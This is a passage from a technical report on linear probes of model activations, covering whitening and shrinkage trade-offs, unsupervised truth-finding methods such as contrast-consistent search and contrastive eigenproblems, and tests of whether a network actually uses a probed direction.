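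The largest eigenvalues dominate a root-mean-square, so a few directions with very high variance can put nearly all the others below the crossover. The Llama-2-7B layer that Emneby and colleagues studied has 4,096 activations, and its top direction has a variance of 25,570, which alone puts the root-mean-square of the eigenvalues at about 400 or more. The ridge direction they selected for birth year had a variance of only 3.83. Whitening would probably improve a difference of means a lot for a yes/no feature along a direction with similar variance, if the covariance is estimated well.

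A tuned ridge probe can get most of this gain without whitening. With 1,100 labels, it reached 75.1% on the quiet feature, compared with 76.5% for the difference of means whitened with the true covariance. The penalty can be small enough for the probe to cancel noise along the ten loud directions, but large enough to keep the probe from fitting noise along the 990 quiet ones.

### The cost of estimating the covariance

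In practice, the covariance has to come from data too. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, derive the resulting loss of accuracy for two normal classes with the same covariance, when the number of activations is a fixed fraction of the number of examples. If the classes are the same size, accuracy approaches

Φ( Δ²·√(1 − d/n) / (2√(Δ² + 4d/n)) )

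where Δ is 2a/s, as in the first section. The 4d/n in the denominator comes from errors in the class means, and the factor √(1 − d/n) from errors in the covariance. The result is much older than this derivation. Raudys (1993), in *On Shape of Pattern Error Function, Initializations and Intrinsic Dimensionality in ANN*, traces it to papers from 1970 and 1972, and notes that accuracy falls to chance as the number of examples approaches the number of dimensions.

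With Δ = 2 and 1,000 activations, the best possible accuracy is 84.1%. Wang and Jiang also give formulas for estimating only the means or only the covariance, which separate the two costs:

| Labels | Only the means estimated | Only the covariance estimated | Both estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 76.5% | 61.8% | 58.6% |
| 2,000 | 79.3% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| 10,000 | 83.0% | 82.9% | 81.7% |

The figures are the same for loud and quiet features. At 1,100 labels, error in the covariance causes most of the loss, but by 10,000 labels the two sources of error contribute about equally.

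The estimated covariance does so much damage because its smallest eigenvalues are too small, and whitening divides by their square roots. If every direction has a true variance of 1, random matrix theory puts the smallest sample eigenvalue at about 0.002 with 1,100 examples and 1,000 activations. Whitening then multiplies that direction by more than 20, when the correct factor is 1. The largest sample eigenvalue is about 3.8, so whitening shrinks its direction by about half. This uneven scaling can change the probe's decisions, whereas scaling every direction equally would not. With 10,000 examples, the sample eigenvalues lie between about 0.47 and 1.73, and whitening multiplies every direction by less than 1.5.

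Unequal class sizes add a bias to the threshold. If 500 of 2,000 training examples are positive, a standard discriminant probe correctly classifies about 64% of new positives and 77% of new negatives. Wang and Jiang give a correction that would bring both to about 71%. Choosing the threshold on validation data should have much the same effect.

### Using unlabelled activations

Activations are easier to collect than labels, so the covariance can be estimated from a much larger set of inputs. Estimating the noise covariance from 10,000 inputs and the class means from 1,100 labelled ones gives an expected accuracy of 75.4%, close to the 76.5% for a perfectly known covariance.

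However, unlabelled activations give the total covariance Σ, which includes the variance that the feature itself produces. Whitening with Σ shrinks the feature's direction more than whitening with N does. For balanced classes, this multiplies n* by

(1 + a²/s²)²

With a = s, n* rises from 1,000 to 4,000, and 1,100 labels give only 68% accuracy even if Σ is known perfectly. A tuned ridge probe reaches about 69% on the whitened activations, well below the 75.1% it reaches on the quiet feature without whitening. The unwhitened probe benefits because the feature's own signal makes its direction twice as loud as the other quiet ones, and whitening with Σ removes that advantage.

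The problem is negligible when the feature contributes little variance along its own direction. With a = 0.1 and s = 1, n* rises by only 2%. The problem is also fairly small when the feature is rare in the unlabelled text, because almost all the inputs then belong to one class. For some features, it's easy to collect many inputs that share a value, such as one-star reviews. Their activations provide a direct estimate of N if the noise is similar in the other class.

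### Fewer examples than activations

Wadia and colleagues make a more general case against whitening. Their argument covers any model trained by gradient descent whose first layer is fully connected and starts from random weights that favour no direction. A linear probe trained this way is the simplest example. They prove that, for fixed training labels, the model's test predictions depend on the inputs only through the inner products between pairs of examples. These inner products measure how similar the examples are, and whitening removes some of that information.

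When there are no more examples than activations, whitening can remove all the information a model could use to generalize. If someone computes the whitening matrix from the training and test inputs together, all examples end up the same length and at right angles to one another. A test example then has no similarity to any training example, so the model's output carries no information about the right answer. If someone computes the matrix using only the training inputs, test examples still overlap with training examples and the model can interpolate between them, but Wadia and colleagues expect poor accuracy.

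A step in a proof by Holstege and colleagues shows that, with balanced labels and centred data, the maximum-margin probe on whitened activations is the shortest weight vector in the original activations that fits every label. The same holds for a ridge probe whatever its penalty, because the whitened examples are orthogonal and equally long, so the penalty shrinks the weights without changing their direction. Tuning the penalty therefore no longer improves accuracy. In the 1,000-activation layer with 900 labels, whitening would reduce the tuned ridge probe's accuracy on the quiet feature from 73.8% to 58.6%, the same as least squares.

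When there are more examples than activations, whitening removes only part of the information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to determine the distribution of a model's predictions. For 1,100 examples with 1,000 activations each, the count is about 600,000 before whitening and at most 100,000 after. For 10,000 examples, it falls only from 9.5 million to 9 million. They expect whitening to have a minimal effect on accuracy when examples far outnumber activations.

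Their experiments mostly support this. For the linear models, they passed CIFAR-10 photographs through an untrained convolutional network and used its 512 outputs as the inputs. They trained on 128 to 5,120 images and stopped each model when its validation error was lowest. Models performed at chance when the whitening matrix was computed with the test images included and the whole dataset had fewer than 512 images. Models that used only training images for whitening did better, but still worse than models trained on unwhitened data. With long enough training, the difference disappeared, as expected for least squares.

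Sampling error in the covariance explains only a small part of this gap. When the researchers computed the whitening matrix from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, more than 100 per dimension, accuracy improved slightly but remained below that of the unwhitened models. The useful signal was probably in the high-variance directions, which whitening shrinks relative to the others, as it does to the high-variance feature in the example.

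The effect can last longer in nonlinear models. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, a 20% gap in performance remained at the largest dataset size, which had more than ten times as many images as there are pixel values in each image. But whitened models trained much faster, because gradient descent learns all directions at the same rate when their variances are equal. A probe for a low-variance feature could benefit from that speed, since some directions need a million or more steps without whitening.

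### When a loud feature misleads the probe

Holstege and colleagues studied a case where high-variance directions are the problem. A maximum-margin probe prefers these directions (see the section on fitting), so it may rely on a high-variance feature that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. Whitening removes this preference.

One test of the idea used synthetic data with two informative coordinates and many noise coordinates. The core coordinate always follows the label. The spurious one is five times as large but agrees with the label for only 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples. Without whitening, a logistic probe used the spurious coordinate for most examples and fitted the exceptions using the noise coordinates.

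Holstege and colleagues derive the limits that the probe's weights approach after whitening when there are more noise coordinates than examples. For their settings, the core coordinate should move the probe's score by about 0.97 in either direction and the spurious one by 0.02. However, the noise in the score on new inputs has a variance proportional to 1/(ψ − 1), where ψ is the number of noise coordinates divided by the number of examples. The variance is about 0.05 at ψ = 1.2, but about 0.97 at ψ = 1.01, where the noise is as large as the signal. In simulations, whitening with the ordinary sample covariance did poorly when the number of noise coordinates equaled the number of examples.

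On real data, they therefore whitened with a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each sample eigenvalue to correct for sampling error. One benchmark was Waterbirds, in which a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. They fitted logistic probes to the last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the probe does worst.

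Whitening raised it by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing, while standardising each activation lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also improved average accuracy over the four groups, so the gain did not come at the expense of the other groups overall. It significantly improved results on CelebA too, where the label is blond hair and the spurious feature is gender.

On MultiNLI, whitening moved the probe towards lower-variance directions but did not significantly change worst-group accuracy. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "not" correlate with contradiction in the training data. Whitening can only discourage a probe from using a spurious feature if that feature has high variance, and Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not. They also suggest that a model may need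 negation to do the task properly.

Whitening helped less with methods that already correct for spurious features. It improved two of the three such methods that Holstege and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, compared with no preprocessing. It made no significant difference for most other combinations of method and dataset, and it reduced worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points in one.

These results are consistent with those of Wadia and colleagues. In both papers, whitening shifts a probe's weight from high-variance directions to low-variance ones. Wadia and colleagues tested on images from the same distribution as the training images, where the high-variance directions were reliable. On Waterbirds, a probe that used only the high-variance background would be right on 95% of the training set, but worst-group accuracy measures performance on the images where the background is misleading.

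Wadia and colleagues also had less data relative to the number of dimensions, and their worst results came from sets with no more examples than dimensions. The Waterbirds training set has more than twice as many images as the ResNet-50 layer has activations, and Holstege and colleagues used shrinkage. Their result is most relevant to a weak feature when the training labels also correlate with a stronger one.

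### Shrinkage, partial whitening and standardisation

Full whitening and no whitening are the two ends of a range. The most common compromise, known as Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, replaces each eigenvalue λᵢ of the covariance matrix with

(1 − α)·λᵢ + α·(average eigenvalue)

and then whitens as usual. An analytical formula picks α. At α = 0 this is full whitening, and at α = 1 it leaves the relative variances unchanged. It puts a floor under the smallest eigenvalues, so no direction gets enormous amplification. Holstege and colleagues used a nonlinear version with a separate adjustment for each eigenvalue. On Waterbirds and CelebA it did better on average than whitening without shrinkage, but not significantly.

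Another compromise is to divide each principal coordinate by the square root of its standard deviation instead of the standard deviation itself. People also whiten only the top components and discard the others, or standardise each activation separately. For the 1,000-activation layer with a known noise covariance, a difference-of-means probe would need these numbers of labels:

| Preprocessing | n* for the loud feature | n* for the quiet feature |
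|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 101,000 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.9 | 14 | 3,600 |
| Square root of standard deviation | 20 | 2,000 |
| Shrinkage, α = 0.5 | 125 | 1,080 |
| Full whitening | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Top 10 components only, whitened | 10 | Feature lost |
| Standardisation, each loud direction confined to one activation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standardisation, loud directions spread evenly over all activations | 10 | 101,000 |

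Partial whitening with α = 0.5 takes only 8% more labels than full whitening for the quiet feature, and an eighth as many for the loud one. This setting, which divides by the square root of the standard deviation, needs no tuning and keeps both features within a factor of about two of their best figures in the table. How well standardisation works depends entirely on how the loud directions line up with the individual activations.

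Shrinkage is also a form of ridge regression. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every eigenvalue of the noise covariance is the same as shrinking them towards their average, apart from an overall scale. For two classes, a difference of means whitened this way points in the same direction as a ridge probe on the unwhitened activations. Someone who has already tuned a ridge probe therefore gains nothing from this kind of whitening if the covariance comes from the same labelled examples.

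The analytical formula can also shrink too little. It minimises the total error in the covariance matrix, which depends mostly on the high-variance directions. In the example layer with 1,100 labels, it gives an α of about 0.04. Wang and Jiang's formula for regularised discriminant analysis predicts that this α raises accuracy on the low-variance feature from 58.6% to about 68%, well below the tuned ridge probe's 75.1%. It is better to choose α by validation accuracy, with the analytical value as one candidate.

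### Comparisons on language models

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector for harmful prompts that applies discriminant analysis with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to the last token's hidden state at each layer. Prompts with the same label differ in length, wording and style, which adds noise that a difference of means ignores. Accounting for this noise raised the F1 score by only 0.5 to 0.8 points.

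The best amount of shrinkage depends on how much training data is available. *HalluTracer* (2026) varies α for a detector of false answers that combines probe scores from different layers. With a sixteenth of the training data, the best α was between 0.55 and 1, which is close to the plain difference of means. Shrinkage barely changed the results of Bhandari and colleagues, who had ample data (280 to 600 training examples per activation).

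That much data makes full whitening safe. Discriminant analysis beat the difference of means on Gemma's validation data, as described earlier, and also in the other two models, with leads of 0.10 to 0.16 in ranking score. Logistic regression on standardised activations scored between the two. In theory, it should nearly match discriminant analysis with so many examples, so the gap suggests too strong a penalty, incomplete training or noise that isn't normally distributed.

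The advantage did not always carry over to other data. On two question sets outside the probes' training data, discriminant analysis beat the difference of means for Gemma and Llama but did worse on both for Qwen. On PopQA, one of the two sets, Qwen's scores were 0.60 with discriminant analysis and 0.67 with the difference of means. The models often asked for clarification on PopQA, and the automatic labelling marked those replies as wrong answers, which may have affected the comparison. Still, a whitened probe depends on the noise covariance of its training data, and new data may have a different one.

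The evidence for whitening only the top components comes from a different task. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes using whitened Llama-2-7B hidden states to choose training examples for other models. Keeping 768 dimensions worked best out of seven sizes from 128 to the full 4,096. The best number for a probe could be quite different, because it depends on where the feature lies in the spectrum.

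*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) warns that some software libraries shrink each class's covariance separately, which breaks down with two examples per class. The remedy is to subtract each class's mean from its examples, pool the centered examples and shrink a single covariance matrix.

### A rule for deciding

1. With ten or more labelled examples per activation, fit least squares or a lightly penalised logistic probe and don't whiten. Whitening would hardly change its predictions.
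2. With fewer, start with a tuned ridge or logistic probe on centred, unwhitened activations. Never whiten fully with a covariance from the labelled examples alone when they number about the same as the activations or fewer.
3. Try whitening if there are at least ten unlabelled inputs per activation from the same kind of data, and the noise variance along the feature's direction is probably below the root-mean-square noise eigenvalue. It is most promising for features that are rare in the unlabelled data or weak compared with the noise along their own direction.
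4. Try it too if the training labels may correlate with a louder feature. In that case, compare the probes on examples where the two features disagree, because ordinary validation accuracy will favour the probe that relies on the loud one.
5. Leave the test inputs out of the covariance, and include several values of α from 0 to 1 in the search. Keep the whitened probe only if it beats the unwhitened one on held-out data.

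## Looking for a weak feature without labels

All the methods so far use labels, if only to subtract one class mean from another. Sometimes reliable labels aren't available, for instance when a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents a statement as true and no human can check the statement. Without labels, a method can't measure which directions covary with the feature, so it has to rely on how much the hidden states vary along a direction, or on a pattern that the feature's values should follow. A supervised probe can find a weak feature if it has enough labels, but an unsupervised method that selects high-variance directions can find the wrong feature however much data it has.

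### Contrast pairs

The top principal component of ordinary hidden states is likely to reflect things like topic or style. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a way to make truth louder first:

1. Write each yes/no question out twice, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
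3. Subtract the average "Yes" hidden state from every "Yes" one, and do the same for "No". This removes the average effect of the answer word.
4. Subtract one hidden state in each pair from the other.

The last step cancels most of what the two texts share, but it doubles the truth signal, because exactly one of the two answers is right. Suppose style has a variance of 10 in each hidden state and a covariance of 8 between the two members of a pair. The variance of style in the differences is then only 4. If truth moves the two members by 0.5 in opposite directions, its variance rises from 0.25 to 1. The ratio of truth variance to style variance therefore rises tenfold, from 0.025 to 0.25.

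The simplest method that Burns and colleagues tried projects each of these differences onto their top principal component and uses the sign to answer the question. It averaged 70.1% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "Yes", and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

### Contrast-consistent search

Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe that turns each hidden state into a probability p that the text is true. It minimises the average over pairs of

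[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, rewards it for pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. Burns and colleagues ran gradient descent from ten random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

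CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, barely more than the top component. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Neither method can tell which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings gave the higher accuracy.

### How a louder feature takes over

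Suppose the pair differences vary along two perpendicular directions. Truth shifts them by +1 or −1 along the first, an unrelated feature shifts them by +2 or −2 along the second, and noise adds a variance of 0.25 along each. The total variance is then 1.25 along the truth direction and 4.25 along the other. The top principal component therefore lies along the unrelated feature's direction and predicts truth with 50% accuracy, although the truth direction would give 97.7%.

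The switch is abrupt. If the unrelated feature moved the differences by 0.9, its total variance would be 1.06 and the top component would be the truth direction. At 1.1, its variance is 1.46, so the top component follows the unrelated feature instead and accuracy drops from 97.7% to 50%. The failure can be harder to notice when the two features are correlated. If the other feature moves the differences by 2 and agrees with truth on 60% of questions, the top component predicts truth with 60% accuracy. It is an almost perfect probe for the other feature, but could be mistaken for a weak truth probe.

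CCS is also biased towards high-variance directions, because weights of a given length produce more extreme probabilities there. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that its consistency loss doesn't prevent this. For any yes/no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe has zero loss if it calls the "Yes" text true and the "No" text false whenever the question has the feature, and does the reverse whenever it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can produce those outputs from real hidden states, so they also ran experiments.

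In one experiment, researchers ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. On the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods fell to chance at identifying the review's sentiment. The top principal component identified the random word instead, as did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights. Supervised logistic regression still identified the sentiment well, so the layer still encoded it.

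A more realistic version inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the methods found Alice's opinion. In another experiment, Alice answered the example questions correctly except when the topic was a company. Almost half the CCS probes gave wrong answers about companies, though the other methods mostly did not. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the company result on three other models, and they generally found weaker effects.

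### Cluster normalisation

Subtracting one member of a pair from the other does not cancel "Banana", even though the word appears in both. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this is because models also represent combinations of features. Suppose a model has a direction for whether exactly one of "positive" and "Banana" is present. Switching from the "negative" text to the "positive" one moves the hidden state one way along this direction for Banana reviews and the opposite way for Shed reviews. These shifts average to zero over the dataset, so subtracting the overall means does not remove them.

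Their remedy is to average the two hidden states in each pair, group the averages with a clustering algorithm, and standardise the "positive" and "negative" hidden states separately within each cluster. If Banana and Shed reviews form separate clusters, this removes the shift. These are the accuracies on Mistral-7B:

| Experiment | Top component | Top component, clustered | CCS | CCS, clustered | Logistic regression |
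|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 51% | 81% | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 68% | 69% | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| True/false claims, default prompt | 66% | 66% | 66% | 65% | 81% |

The last row has no planted distractor. An instruction to interpret each claim literally raised the top component's accuracy to 79%, with or without clustering. So the method doesn't remove sensitivity to wording or separate what a model knows from what it attributes to a character.

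It also assumes that the pair averages contain no information about the right answer. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, "positive" would be the right answer throughout one cluster, and standardising would erase the feature the researcher wanted.

### Contrastive eigenproblems

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) traces CCS's preference for high-variance directions to the confidence loss. CCS reached 87% accuracy on film reviews using hidden states from Llama-2-7B. The confidence loss alone reached 81%, and the consistency loss alone reached 60%. Probes trained on the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component.

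A preference for loud directions helps CCS avoid directions that look consistent only because nothing varies along them. But a direct comparison of the pair differences with the hidden states themselves can do the same job. The paper gives two versions. For a direction w of unit length, the difference version maximises

var(wᵀ(h⁺ − h⁻)) − var(wᵀh⁺) − var(wᵀh⁻) = −2·cov(wᵀh⁺, wᵀh⁻)

and the ratio version maximises

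var(wᵀ(h⁺ − h⁻)) / [var(wᵀh⁺) + var(wᵀh⁻)]

which lies between 0 and 2. Both are eigenvalue problems with exact solutions, so random starting points don't matter. Minimising the variance of the pair sums in the same way gives the same directions. The difference version belongs to a family called contrastive PCA, which *Contrastive Dimension Reduction* (2025) reviews. These methods maximise the variance in one dataset minus γ times the variance in another, and γ = 0 gives the ordinary top component.

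The numbers from the earlier examples show what the change achieves:

| Direction | Variance in each hidden state | Covariance within pairs | Variance of differences | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 10 | 8 | 4 | −16 | 0.20 |
| Truth | 0.375 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Louder feature that also reverses | 1.125 | −1 | 4.25 | 2 | 1.89 |

With only style and truth present, the top component finds style, and both eigenproblems find truth. If a higher-variance feature also reverses within pairs, all three methods find that feature. The ratio version would find truth instead if that feature were noisy enough, because the ratio measures how cleanly a feature reverses, regardless of its variance. In effect, the ratio version whitens the hidden states, which is risky with little data. When there are fewer hidden states than dimensions, many directions reach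 the ratio's maximum of 2 by chance.

On real data, the gains were largest at the full stop after a statement:

| Dataset and token | Top component of differences | Best of the top five components | Top eigenvector, difference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, full stop | 56% | 94% (fourth) | 93% |
| Cities and countries, full stop | 51% | 97% (second) | 99% |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 53% | 92% (second) | 93% |
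| COPA, answer | 54% | 71% (second) | 53% |

In the first three datasets, truth was readable but another feature had higher variance, and the eigenproblem filtered that feature out. In COPA, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, a second feature also reverses. The top eigenvector tracked whether an option described something good or bad, and the second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

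### Stress tests from 2026

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, the top component and several other methods on harder datasets. For maths problems, they added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B. Most lost less than 5 points with unusual punctuation and less than 2 with a change of tense. Cluster normalisation gave no appreciable improvement when the professor's opinion was present. It can help only if the pair averages cluster by that opinion, and the maths problems may differ more in other ways.

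A set of politicians' statements contained a naturally occurring distractor, political leaning. Almost every method's predictions of whether a statement was factually correct matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components.

Rare features are even harder to find. If "Yes" is right for 99% of the questions, truth has only 4% of the variance in the pair differences that it would have in a balanced set. When at least 99% of the training examples were harmless command sequences, no method that relied on them reached a ranking score above 0.75 at separating malicious from harmless sequences. Imbalance did not always hurt. On maths problems, CCS and the top component did worse when every training solution was correct, but about as well as usual or better when every one was wrong.

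Another approach drops the consistency assumption. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) contrasts the correct option in a multiple-choice question with the wrong ones, as in a concealed information test, and needs no truth labels. This method could presumably also fail if a feature unrelated to correctness makes one option stand out.

### What a few labels add

The task that needs the fewest labels is deciding which end of a direction means "true". If a probe is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over nine labelled questions picks the wrong end about 2% of the time. At 60% accuracy, the same reliability takes about 100 labels.

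A researcher can also use labels to choose among a few candidate directions, such as the top ten eigenvectors. If one candidate is 97% accurate and the other nine are at chance, 20 labels will nearly always identify it. If it is 70% accurate, as on COPA, about 100 labels would be enough. Both numbers are far smaller than the number of labels a supervised probe needs to find a low-variance direction among thousands.

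Labels may be available for easy questions even when hard ones have none. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard ones with Bob. They scored each probe by how much it recovered of the performance gap between a probe trained on Bob's answers and one trained on correct answers. Logistic regression on contrast pairs recovered 75%. CCS and the top principal component, which used labels only to choose the sign, each recovered 54%.

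CCS fell to 15% and the top component to 36% when these unsupervised probes were fitted on all the data, including Bob's hard questions, even though this should have given them an advantage. One possible reason is that Bob's answers are another feature that reverses within pairs.

Some methods also add labels to the objective. EleutherAI's VINC-S rewards negative covariance within pairs and similar scores for paraphrases, with an optional term for labelled examples. Canavan and colleagues added labelled number comparisons to the CCS loss, which helped sometimes but not reliably.

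### Recognising the wrong feature

A low CCS loss is no evidence that the probe found truth, since any feature that reverses cleanly between the two statements in a contrast pair can produce one. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because different methods can pick up the same distractor. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the top principal component agreed more often than their accuracies would predict.

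Several checks are more useful:

- Train CCS from many random starting points. If the probes fall into groups that disagree, the pairs probably contain more than one feature that reverses.
- Plot the eigenvalues of the contrastive eigenproblem. One should stand out. On COPA two did, and in general CCS was least reliable on datasets where the eigenvalues were spread out.
- Read the examples with the most extreme projections, which is how the COPA sentiment feature came to light.
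- Score the probe against every other feature that anyone can label, such as sentiment or a speaker's opinion, and look at the questions where that feature and the target disagree.
- Add a distractor at random and see whether the probe follows it. Then reword the prompt without changing the question and see whether the answers change.
- Compare the probe with random directions whose signs come from the same labels. Mallen and colleagues found that random directions with reasonable accuracy were fairly common.

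These checks can show that a probe has found the wrong feature, but only labels for the target can confirm that it has found the right one. Even a few dozen labels can be enough. Canavan and colleagues warn that a probe may fail without anyone noticing if nobody can label any examples like those it will handle.

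## Testing whether the model uses the direction a probe finds

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that a probe may decode a property that later layers never use. If the probe is fitted by least squares, much of its direction may also come from chance covariance along low-variance directions, as described in the section on fitting.

Held-out data and a second sample can reveal covariance that arose by chance. Shuffling the labels shows what the same procedure would score if the labels were unrelated to the hidden states, and running it on an untrained network shows what it would score without anything learned in training. To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden state along that direction and measure how the output changes.

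### Held-out data and a second sample

Testing on held-out prompts was enough to reveal the flaw in the least-squares probe for birth year that Emneby and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7B. Its error was far higher than in training, while the ridge probe's barely changed. On their small transformer, the same test favoured least squares, with an error of 0.00043 against 0.0049 for ridge, even though the least-squares directions barely affect the output. More data would not have helped, because the low-variance directions did covary with the target.

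Held-out error judges the probe as a whole. To check individual principal directions, compute them on one half of the data and use the n examples in the other half to calculate

z = √n · c / (σ_v·σ_f)

where c is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and σ_v and σ_f are their standard deviations. For a direction unrelated to the target, z behaves roughly like a standard normal variable. With 4,096 directions to check, the threshold has to be about ±4.4 to keep the risk of even one false alarm near 5%. A small z doesn't prove that a direction is noise, since a true correlation of 0.05 gives a z of only about 3.2 with 4,000 examples.

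Fitting the probe separately on each half of the data is a similar check on the weights. Weights that come from chance covariance agree in sign between the two fits only about half the time.

### Shuffled labels

Shuffling the labels keeps the class balance but removes any relationship with the inputs. The researcher then repeats the whole procedure, including choosing the layer and tuning the penalty. When there are more activation dimensions than examples, least squares fits even shuffled labels perfectly in training, so only held-out scores are useful for comparison. If shuffled labels score well above chance on held-out data, a step in the procedure, such as choosing the layer by its test accuracy, is leaking information.

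*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a formula for turning such a comparison into a p-value. Repeat the shuffle B times, count how many shuffled scores equal or beat the real one, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p is about 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon, because it didn't correct for multiple comparisons.)

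A probe can easily beat shuffled labels, because it only needs the hidden states to contain some information about the feature, whether or not the network learned the feature or uses it.

### Untrained networks

A harder comparison is a network with the same architecture and random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the input, so a probe can often recover a lot of information from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that predict the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from the hidden states of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers differed significantly from the random copies.

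In a third experiment, a probe on Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The input embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers lowered it to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the probe did clearly better with trained layers than with randomised ones, but much of its success came from the embeddings.

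The gap between trained and untrained networks was even smaller in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025). Probes predicted drug-likeness with a score of 0.586 on a trained molecule-generating network and 0.581 on the same network before training. The two scores differed by at most 0.036 for any property, although only the trained network could generate high-reward molecules.

If a probe is equally accurate on trained and untrained networks, its accuracy is not evidence that the network learned the feature. The trained network may still use the feature, because information that is easy to read from the input can be useful to it.

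A comparison between the trained and untrained networks has to allow for differences in variance. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first principal component at layer 3 of Pythia-160M accounts for 93% of the variance after training and 4 to 5% before. The same feature can therefore have very different salience in the two networks, and the same ridge penalty can shrink its weights by very different amounts.

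Kutluozen and colleagues ran into this problem when they used probes to predict the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes from the hidden states of DINOv3, an image model. With a fixed penalty, the probes had an average R² of 0.88 on the trained model and 0.33 on an untrained one. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation raised these to 0.91 and 0.66. The untrained hidden states had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the fixed penalty put them at a large disadvantage. A fair comparison requires tuning the penalty separately for each network.

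### Reverse regression

Even with tuned penalties, a probe's success is weak evidence of how the network organises its hidden states, because a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough random network. In a simulation with two underlying variables, Kutluozen and colleagues found that probes on random networks were nearly perfect once the networks had about 100 units.

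They therefore also regress the hidden states on the features, as in the report's earlier salience measurements, but with several features at once. The eigenspectrum sets a ceiling on the resulting R², because predictions from r independent features span at most r dimensions and so cannot explain more variance than the top r principal directions. In one of the two drawing styles, the 12 position coordinates explained 21% of the variance in the trained model's hidden states, and the top 12 principal directions explained 61%. The positions therefore reached 35% of the ceiling, compared with 5% in the untrained model.

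These are the results for the same DINOv3 model on several image collections, with the trained model first in each pair:

| Images | Probe R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon scenes, both styles | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 31% / 4% |
| Photographs of faces (CelebA) | 0.39 / 0.07 | 0.17 / 0.07 | 28% / 7% |
| Simple shapes (dSprites) | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 11% / 74% |
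| Simple 3D scenes (3D Shapes) | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 15% / 72% |

On the last two collections, the untrained model has a much higher reverse R². Position, size and colour cause much of the pixel variance in such simple images, and a random network that stays close to its input keeps that variance. For 3D Shapes, the raw pixels have a reverse R² of 0.84. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a high reverse R² as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a set of features dominates a learned representation.

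Reverse R² is a poor test of whether a network uses a weak feature. A low value means that other things cause most of the activation variance, which is true of any weak feature by definition. In the simulation, two sets of networks were trained to output the two variables, one with a penalty on weight size and one without. Both sets needed the variables for the output, and a probe could read them perfectly in both, but reverse R² was 0.99 with the penalty and 0.78 without. Larger DINOv3 models also gave better probes but a lower reverse R².

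### Weights and signal patterns

The probe's weight vector is often a poor choice of direction for moving a hidden state. A two-activation example in the first section showed that the best probe can give weight to an activation that carries no signal, because doing so helps cancel noise.

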